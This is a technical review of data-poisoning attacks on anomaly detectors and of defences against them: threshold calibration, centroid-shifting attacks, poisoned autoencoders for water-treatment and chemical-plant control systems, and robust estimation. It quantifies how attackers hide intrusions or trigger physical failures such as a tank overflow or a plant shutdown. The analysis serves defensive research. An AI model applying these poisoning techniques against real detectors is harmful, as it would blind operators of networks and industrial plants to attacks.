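High-scoring normal events stay in the set, so it keeps the top of the normal distribution. Bashari and colleagues prove that the false alarm rate can't exceed α + 1/(n₀ + 1) if the outliers left in the set still tend to score high and m is at most α(n + 1). With 1,000 scores and a 1% target, the second condition limits m to ten labels. In their experiments, the method also kept the false alarm rate within the target when m was larger.

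They tested it on nine datasets, contaminating the training and calibration data at the same rate and averaging over 100 random splits. Six of the datasets used everyday photographs as normal events and images from other collections as outliers. With a target of 1%, the averages over those six were:

| Treatment of the calibration data | False alarms at 1% contamination | At 3% | At 5% | Detection rate at 5%, relative to no cleaning |
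|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete the highest scores | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Label the 50 highest scores | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Label 50 random records and use only those | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove every outlier (an ideal case) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |

Deleting the highest scores detects the most outliers only because it sets the threshold too low. This method exceeded the target every time, even though it was given the true number of outliers to delete, which an operator wouldn't know. The 2.7% figure implies that more than half of the deleted records were normal.

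Calibrating on 50 random records produced no alarms because the smallest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 2%, which is above the 1% target. A clean calibration set needs at least 99 records for a 1% target and 999 for 0.1%. Labelling the 50 most suspicious records in a large contaminated set is therefore much more useful than labelling 50 at random.

Results on the Shuttle dataset were similar. With 3% contamination and a 2% target false alarm rate, 40 to 50 labels brought the detection rate almost to the level achieved with a perfectly clean calibration set. But higher contamination also weakened the model, so fewer of the outliers ranked among the 50 highest scores. Labelling therefore removed fewer of them, and the false alarm rate dropped below the target again.

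Bashari and colleagues assume that the outliers are not adversarial, but an attacker could exploit Label-Trim with unusual but harmless traffic, like the chaff on the Abilene network. A person who checks this traffic may correctly label it harmless, so it stays in the calibration set and keeps the threshold high. Label-Trim also ignores poison with low scores, although this matters less because such poison can change the threshold only slightly.

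*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) offers statistical tests of whether the share of outliers in a dataset exceeds a chosen limit, which can help an operator decide whether the data needs cleaning. The tests work well only if the scores clearly separate outliers from normal events, so they are least effective when the poison has already damaged the model.

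### Labelled validation data and adaptive thresholds

An operator who has labelled attacks as well as normal events can set the threshold to account for both false alarms and missed detections. Ha, Beuster and colleagues (2026) did this for a factory network that uses private 5G in *Improving the Reliability of Anomaly Detection for Encrypted OPC UA Traffic*. Their detectors are classifiers trained on known attacks, but the same tuning works for any score. Devices that reconnect to the network change its traffic, which raised one detector's false alarm rate from 4.9% to 7.6%.

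They therefore used a higher threshold during connection changes and for 35 seconds afterwards. They used labelled validation data to choose the threshold that gave the fewest false alarms without lowering the detection rate by more than a fixed amount. With a permitted loss of 5 percentage points, that detector's false alarm rate fell to 4.7%, but its detection rate on new data fell by 6.3 points, from 72% to 66%. Even without poisoning, the loss on new data can therefore exceed a limit set on validation data.

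A poisoner can move such a threshold only by changing the validation records or their labels. Suppose the operator of the idealised detector has 100 labelled attacks and chooses the highest threshold that catches 95 of them. With correct labels, the threshold is about 3.4, and only 0.04% of normal events raise alarms. If ten of the labelled attacks are actually normal events, the threshold has to drop until it catches at least five of those ten. It ends up close to the average normal score, and almost half of all normal events raise alarms. Tuning for a detection rate reverses the earlier asymmetry, because a few low-scoring events mislabelled as attacks can cause many false alarms.

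A threshold that changes with context gives the attacker another target. Ha and colleagues assume that the records of connection changes are trustworthy and that attackers do not trigger those changes themselves. An attacker who could force a device to reconnect might switch on the higher threshold just before an attack.

Some detectors adjust their thresholds after every event. A simple version with a 1% target alarm rate adds 0.099 to the threshold after each alarm and subtracts 0.001 after each event that raises none. These steps balance when 1% of events raise alarms, so the threshold settles at the 99th percentile of recent scores. The poisoner only has to send events and needs no access to stored data.

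In the idealised detector, if 2% of live events are poison with scores around 5, the threshold climbs to about 5, where half of the poison raises alarms and almost no normal event does. The overall alarm rate is still 1%, but the detector now misses about half of real attacks with similar scores. Once the poison stops, the threshold takes about 2,000 events to fall back to 3. A fixed threshold would stay too high until someone recalibrated it, so adaptation makes this damage easier to cause but temporary.

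### What clean calibration data can repair

Clean calibration data can undo displacement completely. In the image experiments, with handwritten digits as the outliers and 5% contamination of both the training and the calibration data, the detector found only 13% of outliers at a 1% target. The same model with clean calibration data found 33%. With clean calibration data and only 1% contamination of the training data, the detector found 35%, so nearly all of the loss came from the threshold. The model used image features from a pretrained network, which probably explains why contaminating the training data did it so little harm.

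Calibration data also have to resemble the normal events that the detector will later score. In another simulation by Araz and Spannowsky, the scores of normal events grew by 25% after calibration, and the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 10%. Clean calibration data do not protect against evasion either. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that the guarantee no longer holds when an attacker alters the traffic being checked, because the altered traffic's scores do not follow the calibration distribution.

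If poisoning has made a detector worse at separating attacks from normal events, clean calibration data cannot fix that. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the conformal guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the model is, but for an anomaly detector this guarantee covers only false alarms. A calibration set of normal events contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate how many attacks the detector will miss.

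For example, recalibrating the detector whose centre had moved from 0 to 2 would restore its intended false alarm rate, but it would still miss nearly all the attacks centred on 4.5. The water-treatment detectors also still performed poorly, even though their thresholds were set using clean, labelled data.

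## Can an operator see poisoning in the alarm rate?

An operator can see some kinds of poisoning in the alarm rate, but not all. If poison shifts the range of events that a detector accepts as normal, false alarms rise because some harmless events now fall outside the range. Poison that widens the range lowers the false alarm rate, while other poison leaves it almost unchanged. These differences matter most for detectors that keep learning from the events they accept, because an attacker can poison them by sending events, without access to stored data.

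### How much effort it takes to move the centre

Kloft and Laskov studied a detector with a movable centre and a fixed radius. It discards every event that raises an alarm. When an event raises no alarm, the detector adds it to the training data and recalculates the centre.

The attacker wants the detector to accept a hostile event that is outside the accepted range, and tries to drag the centre towards that event. Events that raise an alarm don't move the centre, so the attacker can only use events within the radius. The accepted event that moves the centre furthest is at the edge, in the direction of the hostile event. The edge moves with the centre, so the attacker can then repeat the step from the new edge.

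Nelson and Joseph calculated in 2006 how many events this takes if the detector never discards old data. If it starts with n normal points, its centre after i attack events is the average of n + i points, so each further event moves the centre less than the last. The total displacement D, measured in radii, is at most ln(1 + i/n). To move the centre by D, the attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) events, a number that grows exponentially with D.

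A detector that keeps all its past data can't adapt quickly enough to legitimate changes, so Kloft and Laskov analysed one with a memory of fixed size n, which drops some old data for each new event. Each attack event moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however long the attack has lasted, so D = i/n after i attack events.

| Distance the centre must move, in radii | Attack events needed if the detector keeps everything (n = 1,000 at the start) | Attack events needed with a fixed memory of 1,000 |
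|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 |

Kloft and Laskov also tried dropping the stored point closest to each new event, which keeps the remaining data varied. In simulations the centre still moved at a steady rate, and in high-dimensional data it moved faster than in the table.

Real attacks may need only a small displacement. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and compared them with 20 real exploits (inputs that take advantage of software flaws). The most distant exploit lay only 0.18 radii outside the accepted range. At that distance, the attacker needs just 17 extra events when memory is unlimited. In a test with 250 training requests and an attacker who controlled all the new data, the attacks succeeded once the number of events reached 2% to 35% of the training set's size.

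### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

A working detector also receives normal events, which pull the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the new events and the centre has already moved by D radii. The next event then moves it, on average, by:

(ν − (1 − ν) × D) / n

An attack event pulls the centre forward by a full radius, and a normal event pulls it back by D, both divided by the size of the memory. These pulls balance on average when D = ν/(1 − ν). Even with unlimited time, an attacker with 5% of the data can move the centre by at most 0.053 radii on average, and one with 20% by at most 0.25 radii.

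By the same formula, an attacker needs to supply a share D/(1 + D) of the data to reach a given distance D. This share was 5.5% for the exploit closest to the accepted range and 15.2% for the most distant one. Simulations came close to both figures. The attack with the closest exploit failed with 4.5% of the data and succeeded with 6%, while the attack with the most distant one failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. Kloft and Laskov expect such shares to be very hard to produce on a busy website. They would be much easier to produce on a site with few visitors.

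### Freezing updates when false alarms rise

The formula assumes that the detector learns from every normal event. But as the centre moves, some normal events behind it fall outside the radius. The detector raises false alarms on these events and discards them. The attack can then speed up, because the discarded events would have pulled the centre back most strongly.

Kloft and Laskov propose using the false alarm rate as a measure of the attack's progress. Once it exceeds a limit α, the operator loads an earlier safe state and switches off updates. The average displacement then stays below:

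(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 10% of the data, a limit of 0.5% gives a maximum of 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejected a normal event. The limit prevents the attack from speeding up, but it doesn't hold the attack back any more than the normal data already do.

In an idealised case, the false alarm rate reacts little at first. If normal events follow a bell curve in one dimension and the detector's radius is 3.29 standard deviations, 0.1% of normal events fall outside it and raise an alarm.

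| Displacement, in radii | Share of data the attacker needs | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.10% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 0.12% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 0.17% |
| 0.18 | 15% | 0.35% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.68% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 5.0% |

The shares come from D/(1 + D), which ignores rejected normal events, so it overstates the share the attacker needs in the bottom row. With a limit of 0.5%, updates would freeze at a displacement of about 0.22 radii. By then the detector would accept an exploit 0.18 radii outside the original range. Web requests have many more dimensions than this example, so their false alarm rates would differ.

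To find a practical limit, Kloft and Laskov set the radius for a false alarm rate of 0.1% and calculated the centre from 1,000 normal requests. They fed the detector a mixture of normal requests and poison aimed at the most distant exploit. After each step, they measured the false alarm rate on 500 normal requests kept out of the training data. They did ten runs for each of a range of attack shares and recorded the highest false alarm rate within 10,000 steps.

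They judged from these peaks that 0.5% was a reasonable limit. They warn that a much lower limit would keep updates switched off almost permanently, while a much higher one would let an attack through.

A set of 500 requests is small for this purpose. The 0.5% limit is 2.5 requests, so two false alarms are acceptable and three stop the updates. A clean detector with a true rate of 0.1% would produce three or more in about 1.4% of such samples. If an operator checked a fresh sample every day, updates would freeze about five times a year by chance. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and letting the detector learn from it only once there is enough to estimate the rate reliably.

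The evidence for freezing is mostly the mathematical bound, which limits how far an attacker with a small share of the data can get. No attack in the experiments failed because the updates froze. Kloft and Laskov present the simulations with the two exploits as a test of the 0.5% limit, but the attacker with 16% of the data still succeeded in those simulations.

Freezing also depends on how the operator reacts to false alarms. Kloft and Laskov keep the radius fixed because an attacker could also poison a self-adjusting one, but they note that operators usually tune it by hand after inspecting alarms. An operator who enlarges the radius in response to extra false alarms removes the warning and brings the hostile event closer to being accepted.

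### When silence is the warning sign

False alarms reveal a displaced centre because the accepted range keeps its size, so it must leave some normal events behind as it moves. Poison can change the range in other ways:

| Effect on the accepted range | False alarm rate | Example from the idealised detectors |
|---|---|---|
| It moves but keeps its size | Rises | Centre moves from 0 to 2: from 0.27% to 16% |
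| It becomes wider | Falls | Threshold rises from 3 to 4.69: from 0.135% to 0.00014% |
| It gains a new region around the attack | Hardly changes | A second hump in the learned density, with the threshold reset to hold the rate at 0.135% |
| It becomes narrower | Rises | Copies of an average event fill half the training data: from 0.135% to 1.7% |

On the Abilene network, chaff in the training data reduced both the PCA detector's detections and its false alarms. A rule that stops updates only when false alarms rise would not have stopped that attack, but one that also reacts to an unexplained fall could have.

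Live alarm counts are a poor basis for either rule because they mix false alarms with real attacks, and the attacker can influence both. A drop in alarms may only mean a quiet week. An attacker could also send strange but harmless traffic to set off alarms and freeze the updates, so the detector goes out of date. An operator should measure the false alarm rate on normal events that the attacker can't alter and the detector never learns from, and investigate any rise or fall.

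A fall in the alarm rate is harder to notice than a rise. At a design rate of 0.1%, a set of 500 normal events produces half a false alarm on average, so a count of zero is no evidence of a fall. With 3,000 events the average is three, and a healthy detector would produce none only about 5% of the time. Comparing the threshold and the scores of the same stored events before and after each update can reveal smaller changes than counting alarms.

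Poisoning can make a detector accept the attack and events similar to it. An operator can miss this change even with a perfect measurement of the alarm rate on normal events. To find it, the operator also has to test the detector on attacks.

### Poison that leaves normal data alone

In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) designed poison that causes no extra false alarms. An industrial control system reads sensors and operates pumps and valves in response. Their attacker fakes the readings of one sensor, and both the controller and the detector receive the false values. For example, if the sensor reading for a full tank is faked to show that it is almost empty, the controller keeps filling the tank until it overflows.

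The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. After training on normal readings, it reconstructs similar ones accurately, so a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. The network processes short sequences of consecutive readings. The detector raises an alarm only if the largest error among the monitored signals stays above the threshold for a whole detection window, which avoids alarms over brief spikes. It retrains regularly on new data that raised no alarm.

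The attacker sends a series of false signals, each a little closer to the planned attack but still similar enough to normal data for the current detector to accept. The retrained detector also had to raise no alarms on normal data. If it did, one of the two methods for generating poison added clean data until the alarms stopped. An operator who froze updates only when false alarms rose would have had no reason to freeze them.

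They tested seven attacks based on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant built for research in Singapore. The recordings did not include the true water levels during the attacks, so they recreated the attacks by altering normal data. The attacker knew everything about the detector. The table gives the average number of poison sequences needed with the simpler method, which moves step by step from the normal signal towards the attack.

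| Attack number and false water level | Input length 2 | Input length 10 | Input length 20 | Input length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, rises slowly* | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 7, suddenly too high | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 16, falls slowly* | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| 31, suddenly too low* | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| 32, suddenly too high | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33, suddenly too high | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36, suddenly too low | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

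\* Threshold of 0.1; the other attacks faced a threshold of 0.2, with signals scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.

The attacker succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations. A combination counts as failed if the program found no working poison within 300 attempts. The other method, which calculates how a change in the poison would alter the trained network, succeeded in 20 combinations but never with attack 31.

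Even a few poison sequences can be a lot of data. In tests on artificial signals, each sequence was a tenth as long as the original training data. Many attacks needed several times more poison than original data. Kravchik and colleagues think this gives detectors some natural resistance to poisoning, because staff have more time to notice a long attack.

A follow-up paper, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022), added recordings from two water distribution systems, one of them simulated. On these recordings, the simpler method succeeded in seven of eight tests, using one to eight sequences. The paper also tested what happens when the attacker is wrong about the type of detector. Poison designed for the autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a different type of neural network, although it lowered the attacks' scores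 by a similar amount. Keeping the type of detector secret may therefore help, until an attacker finds it out.

The 2026 water-treatment experiment described earlier added recorded attacks directly to the training data. That is easier than poisoning in Kravchik's setup, where the attacker first had to get every poison sequence past the detector.

### How the physical process limited the attacker

Changing one sensor's readings in a recording leaves everything else as it was, but in a working plant the controllers react to the false readings and change the flows, levels and valve positions that the detector also monitors. Kravchik and colleagues studied this on a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant model that engineers often use to test control systems. Their attacker falsified one flow reading to force the plant to shut down at a different point.

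In one attack, the sensor reported too high a flow out of a separator, a vessel that separates liquid from gas. The controller closed a valve to compensate, and liquid built up in the separator. The controller then gradually reopened the valve. When the false readings stopped, the flow suddenly appeared much too low, so the controller opened the valve further. Liquid rushed into the next vessel, which reached its safety limit, and the plant shut down.

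The poison caused similar chain reactions, which made the attacker's work harder. Simple guesses at how the other signals would respond were too inaccurate, so the detector raised alarms on the poison. The poison could also shut the plant down too early, and the same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it started.

To overcome this, the researchers trained one model to predict how the other signals would respond and another to predict whether the plant would shut down. The attacker usually injected poison only when the predicted chance of a shutdown was below 40%, and launched the attack only when it was above 80%.

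| Attack | Poison sequences | Alerts during the attack without poisoning | Alerts during the attack after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| 3 | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 133 | 0 |

All four attacks succeeded. The 71 remaining alerts in attack 2 came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful. If this detector normally raised no alarms, the operator would have seen no change after the poisoning, because the alarm count can't fall below zero.

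The physical process made the attack harder but didn't prevent it. However, the attacker in this experiment had a complete simulation to practise on. The shutdown predictor used data from 518 to 19,537 simulated cases per attack, and nobody could safely collect that data on a real plant. The results are a better guide to what a very well-informed attacker could do than to how often such attacks would succeed.

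### What the countermeasures gained and cost

The researchers tested three ways of making the detector harder to poison. The simplest was a lower threshold. At 0.2, the two attacks with slowly changing water levels needed only one or two poison sequences at every input length. At 0.1, attack 3 needed up to eight with the simpler method, and attack 16 succeeded only at the shortest length. On the whole SWaT dataset, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without producing any false alarms. But that dataset contains only seven days of normal operation, and over a longer period, harmless changes at a plant could exceed such a tight threshold.

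With longer input sequences, the attacker usually needed more poison, as the table of water-level attacks shows. But the average F1 score over all SWaT attacks fell from 0.846 at length 1 to 0.824 at length 40. The researchers did not report the false alarm rate separately, and F1 falls when either false alarms or misses increase, so it is unclear which error grew.

The benefit may also depend on screening the data before each retraining. Some tests on artificial signals skipped this screening and added all the poison at once. In those tests, poison designed for detectors with a short input length usually also worked on detectors with longer ones.

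Poisoning paired detectors also took more sequences, though the researchers tested this only on artificial signals. They ran a detector with an input length of 2 alongside one with a length of 22, and either could raise an alarm. For the smaller of two attacks, poisoning the detectors separately took 5 and 3 sequences, while poisoning both at once took 12. For the larger attack, it took 8 and 5 sequences separately and 62 together.

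The increase in false alarms is unknown here too, but the rule limits it. If each detector has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the pair's rate is between 0.1% (if their false alarms always coincide) and 0.2% (if they never do).

### Telling poisoning from honest drift

Most operators have to keep updating their detectors. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier research on two recordings of the same testbed, made at different times. Conditions had changed so much that a detector trained on the older recording was useless on the newer one until the researchers retrained it.

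Such changes, known as drift, can look much like poisoning. In both cases the new data differ slightly from the old, the detector accepts most of them, and its model of normal activity shifts. Drift can also trigger the freeze that is meant to stop poisoning. If normal activity changes faster than the detector learns, false alarms rise, and the operator switches off the updates that would have fixed them.

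Two sets of normal data can help to separate the two. One is the stored set from before the change, and the other consists of recent events that someone has verified as normal. Take the one-dimensional detector with a radius of 3.29, and suppose that either normal activity or the centre moves by 0.18 radii:

| What happened | False alarm rate on stored normal data | False alarm rate on recent verified data |
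|---|---|---|
| Normal activity drifted and the detector has not learned the change | 0.10% | 0.35% |
| Normal activity drifted and the detector followed | 0.35% | 0.10% |
| Normal activity stayed the same and poison moved the centre | 0.35% | 0.35% |

An operator with only the stored set could not tell poisoning from drift that the detector had followed correctly, and one with only recent data could not tell it from drift that the detector had not yet learned. Comparing false alarms on both sets works less well if drift and poisoning happen together, and it cannot detect poisoning that leaves false alarms unchanged.

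The recent data must also come from a source that the attacker doesn't control. A second sensor protects against faults, but Kravchik and colleagues point out that an attacker who can reach one sensor can often reach the others, because they share a location, the same protection and usually a supplier. Checking whether related signals are still consistent may help more. A real change in flow also affects levels and valves. In the chemical plant simulation, the poison raised alarms until the researchers could predict those effects.

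Drift can hinder the attacker too. Kravchik and colleagues expect ordinary changes in a plant to make old poison ineffective over time. An attacker who adds poison slowly enough to resemble drift therefore risks the earlier poison losing its effect before the attack is ready.

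## Which detectors and defences keep both errors low?

Resetting the thresholds on clean data did not fix the water-treatment detectors, because the contamination had damaged their models. It harmed some kinds of detector far more than others. Ozbek and colleagues ran eleven detectors through the same test in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*.

### Eleven detectors on the SWaT data

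The recordings come from SWaT, the research water plant in Singapore. They contain 449,919 readings of 44 signals, and 12% of the readings fall within attacks. Each detector learned from normal readings only, to which the researchers had done one of three things:

- Random injection adds attack readings picked at random, as if someone had filed them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack readings that lie closest to the average normal reading.
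- Feature noise adds small random errors to some of the normal readings.

The experiments altered or added data equal to between 1% and 10% of the clean training set's size, but kept the validation data used to set the thresholds clean. Detectors could do worse at a plant whose validation data were also contaminated.

They chose each threshold for the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

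Isolation forest, for example, has a clean detection rate of 58% and a precision of about 98%, which gives an F1 of 0.73. Ozbek and colleagues emphasise F1 and the miss rate over false alarms. The table adds the false alarm rate implied by F1, the miss rate and the share of attacks in the data.

| Detector | What it measures | Clean F1 | Clean miss rate | Clean false alarm rate (implied) | Worst F1 loss |
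|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Error in reconstructing 30 readings in a row | 0.881 | 20% | – | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | Crowding compared with neighbours | 0.876 | 14% | 1.5% | 0.660 |
| Angle-based (ABOD) | Angles to nearby records | 0.874 | 20% | 0.4% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | Error in reconstructing one reading | 0.867 | 20% | 0.6% | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 23% | 0.7% | 0.648 |
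| One-class SVM | Position relative to a boundary around the data | 0.814 | 29% | 0.4% | 0.068 |
| PCA | Variation outside the main components | 0.813 | 31% | 0.1% | 0.045 |
| Histogram | Rarity of each signal's value | 0.771 | 34% | 0.7% | 0.007 |
| Cluster-based | Distance to large clusters | 0.754 | 39% | 0.2% | 0.182 |
| Isolation forest | How quickly random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 42% | 0.1% | 0.000 |
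| Minimum covariance determinant (MCD) | Distance from a robust centre | 0.726 | 32% | 2.6% | 0.126 |

The LSTM autoencoder has no false alarm figure because it labels windows of readings, among which attacks have a different share.

No detector in the table has low errors both before and after contamination. Isolation forest did not get worse with contamination, but it already missed 42% of attacks when its training data were clean. LOF had the lowest miss rate with clean training data but one of the largest declines after contamination. Its F1 fell as low as about 0.22, and the nearest-neighbour and angle-based detectors fell to about 0.20, which is no better than raising an alarm at every reading.

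An F1 that low doesn't show which error grew. All three detectors missed more than 70% of attacks in at least one setting. Ozbek and colleagues warn that a lower miss rate in other settings may only mean that the best available threshold flagged a great many normal readings.

The large losses occur because some detectors compare each reading with only a few training records. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training record, so five similar attack records are enough to hide an attack. LOF uses 20 neighbours and the angle-based detector uses 10, so they are nearly as easy to mislead. Isolation forest builds each tree from 256 records, of which only two or three are attacks when contamination is 1%. The histogram detector counts how often each signal falls in each range of values, and a few attack readings barely change those counts.

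Part of the damage may be an artefact of how the researchers split the data. They assigned individual readings to the training and test sets at random, so consecutive readings from the same attack could end up in both. These near-duplicates would most harm a detector that relies on close neighbours. Still, Bershtman and Cohen found the same pattern on 47 other datasets, with heavy losses for LOF and light ones for isolation forest.

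Feature noise did little harm to any detector, though the researchers tried only one noise level. Similarity-targeted injection often did less harm than random injection at low doses, but at 10% it severely harmed some of the detectors that rely on neighbours. An attack reading close to the average normal reading isn't necessarily close to other attacks, so training on it may not cause a detector to miss many of them.

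The choice between the autoencoder and PCA depends on how likely contamination is. The autoencoder's F1 is 0.054 higher on clean data, but its worst F1 loss from contamination is 0.257 larger. On those figures, PCA has the higher expected F1 once the chance of the worst contamination exceeds about one in five. PCA also trained in 1.5 seconds, while the autoencoder took about two minutes.

The ranking could change with more tuning. Ozbek and colleagues tuned PCA and the SVM but left the other non-neural detectors at or near their default settings. They also chose the final settings of both neural networks partly by F1 under 10% similarity-targeted injection, which may inflate the networks' scores on that test.

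### Why PCA survived here but failed on Abilene

PCA's F1 score fell by only 0.045 on the SWaT data, but on the Abilene network, 20% chaff reduced PCA almost to guessing. The main difference is how the poison was made. Ozbek and colleagues added real attack readings to the SWaT data without adapting them to any detector. The Abilene attacker added variance to one chosen flow, and PCA picks its components by variance.

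In the two-dimensional PCA example, normal traffic has a standard deviation of 10 along the daily rhythm and 1 along the target flow. Suppose 5% of the training slots contain ordinary attacks, each adding 5 units to the flow at random times. The flow's variance rises from 1 to about 2.2, still far below the rhythm's variance of 100, so the principal component stays where it was.

If the attacker adds chaff that rises and falls with the daily rhythm, with a standard deviation of only 1.8, the flow and the rhythm vary together and the component turns by 10°. At the original threshold, that turn alone raised false alarms to 13% and misses to 17%. The locally informed attacker on Abilene timed the chaff in much the same way.

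Chaff also raised the threshold on Abilene, whereas the clean validation data on SWaT would have corrected any such shift. This can explain only part of the gap, because the Abilene ROC curve fell as well. The data differ too, since network traffic has no natural ceiling to limit the chaff, whereas a tank's level has to stay between empty and full.

Madani and Vlajic (2018), in *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection Under Adversarial Contamination*, tested intrusion detectors that keep retraining on new data and found the opposite ranking from the SWaT study. Their autoencoder's detection accuracy was more than 15% better than a PCA detector's, and it was more stable under poisoning. In their setup, the detector screens the data it will later learn from, and the autoencoder kept contamination just below 2%. This screening gives a detector with better initial accuracy an advantage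 that it lacks when someone adds the bad records directly.

### Deep detectors on network traffic

Most comparisons report a single score, but *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022) gives precision and detection rate separately, so both errors can be calculated. It covers six neural detectors on three sets of network traffic, with attacks making up 0% to 12% of the training data.

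CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which simulates a complex network under modern attacks, is the most realistic of the three datasets. The test data had the same composition throughout, so the number of false alarms per 100 attacks rises and falls with the false alarm rate.

| Detector | Misses, clean | Misses, 12% contamination | False alarms per 100 attacks, clean | False alarms per 100 attacks, 12% contamination |
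|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUAD | 26% | 53% | 45 | 67 |
| Deep autoencoder | 42% | 58% | 25 | 55 |
| NeuTraLAD | 44% | 74% | 25 | 81 |
| ALAD | 48% | 63% | 57 | 76 |
| DAGMM | 59% | 79% | 56 | 133 |
| DSEBM | 63% | 64% | 88 | 89 |

Both errors clearly grew in five of the six detectors. These detectors had become worse at separating anomalies from normal data. A badly placed threshold is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had chosen each threshold for the best F1 on a labelled fifth of the test data. DSEBM barely changed, but like isolation forest on the SWaT data, it separated anomalies poorly to begin with. Results varied widely between runs for some detectors, especially NeuTraLAD and DAGMM, so the detectors' exact ranking under contamination is uncertain.

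Contamination affected DSEBM differently on the older KDDCUP data. Its false alarms rose from 6 to 15 per 100 attacks, but it missed about 1% of attacks whether the training data were clean or contaminated. A study that measured only misses would not have detected the damage.

DUAD's built-in defence groups the training records into clusters, keeps the clusters that vary least, and repeats this selection during training. On NSL-KDD, another older dataset, this kept DUAD's F1 at about 0.92 at every level of contamination. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, its F1 fell from 0.68 to 0.44 because the selection could not remove the many attacks that closely resemble normal traffic.

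An average over all attacks can also hide a complete failure to detect one. When the researchers contaminated the autoencoder's training data with 1% botnet traffic (from a group of hijacked computers), its F1 fell from 0.63 to 0.53, and it no longer detected any of the botnet's traffic. With 5% mixed attacks, it raised more false alarms but caught slightly more infiltration and SQL injection attacks than before, so a test on only those two would have shown better detection.

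### Robust estimation

One way to defend a detector is to build it from estimates that a few bad records can't move far. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push it to any extreme. This is practically zero for the mean and standard deviation, but 50% for the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD).

Take the idealised detector again, with anomalies making up 5% of the training data. The median of the mixture is 0.07. The MAD, multiplied by the usual 1.4826, is 1.06, so the threshold is:

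0.07 + 3 × 1.06 = 3.26

At this threshold, the detector misses 4% of attacks and raises alarms on 0.06% of normal events.

| Share of anomalies in the training data | Threshold from mean and standard deviation | Misses | Threshold from median and MAD | Misses | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 2.3% | 3.00 | 2.3% | 0.135% |
| 5% | 4.69 | 38% | 3.26 | 4.1% | 0.056% |
| 10% | 5.91 | 82% | 3.57 | 7.7% | 0.018% |
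| 20% | 7.71 | 99.7% | 4.47 | 30% | 0.0004% |
| 40% | 9.94 | practically 100% | 9.42 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

A breakdown point of 50% guarantees only that the threshold stays finite while fewer than half of the records are bad. As the last two rows show, the threshold at 40% is finite but so high that the detector is useless.

Robust estimates are also less precise on clean data, because they use less of the information in each record. With 100 clean training scores, the ordinary threshold typically falls within about 0.23 of its target and the robust one within about 0.37. A threshold that is 0.37 too low raises the false alarm rate from 0.135% to 0.43%.

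The robust threshold has a more serious drawback when the unusual records are legitimate. Suppose the 5% of records around 5 come from harmless maintenance. The robust threshold ignores them as it would ignore poison, so the detector raises an alarm on 96% of maintenance events. Its overall false alarm rate is 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary threshold. The calculation is the same as in the poisoned case because the scores don't distinguish rare normal activity from an attack.

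The smart-meter detector that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied shows the cost of robustness on real data, since its Cauchy versions limited losses best but raised more false alarms. The Huber loss is a compromise between the Cauchy loss and least squares. If a record lies at a distance s from the candidate threshold, and β is a tuning constant, the record's pull on the threshold is:

- least squares: s
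- Huber loss: s up to a distance of β, and β beyond that
- Cauchy loss: β²s / (β² + s²)

When β is 1, a record 10 units away has a pull of 10 under least squares, 1 under the Huber loss and about 0.1 under the Cauchy loss. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025), in *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, prove that the pull is never greater under the Cauchy loss than under the Huber loss with the same β.

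They nevertheless recommend the Huber loss. With clean training data, the Huber version went 364 days between false alarms, the same as least squares and about eight times as long as the Cauchy version. The researchers assign 364 days when a test has only one false alarm, so these figures are based on only a few events. Poisoning is rare, so an operator using the Cauchy version would get extra false alarms nearly all the time and benefit from its extra protection only occasionally. When poisoning did occur, the Huber version still limited losses better than least squares.

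The recommendation applies only to a version of the Huber loss that gives more weight to records above the candidate upper threshold than to records below it, which keeps the threshold from settling too low. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in 2022 that without those weights, the Huber loss did no better on clean data than the Cauchy loss. Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee, in *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, call the general problem overcompensation, in which a robust method raises false positives when there is no attack to correct for.

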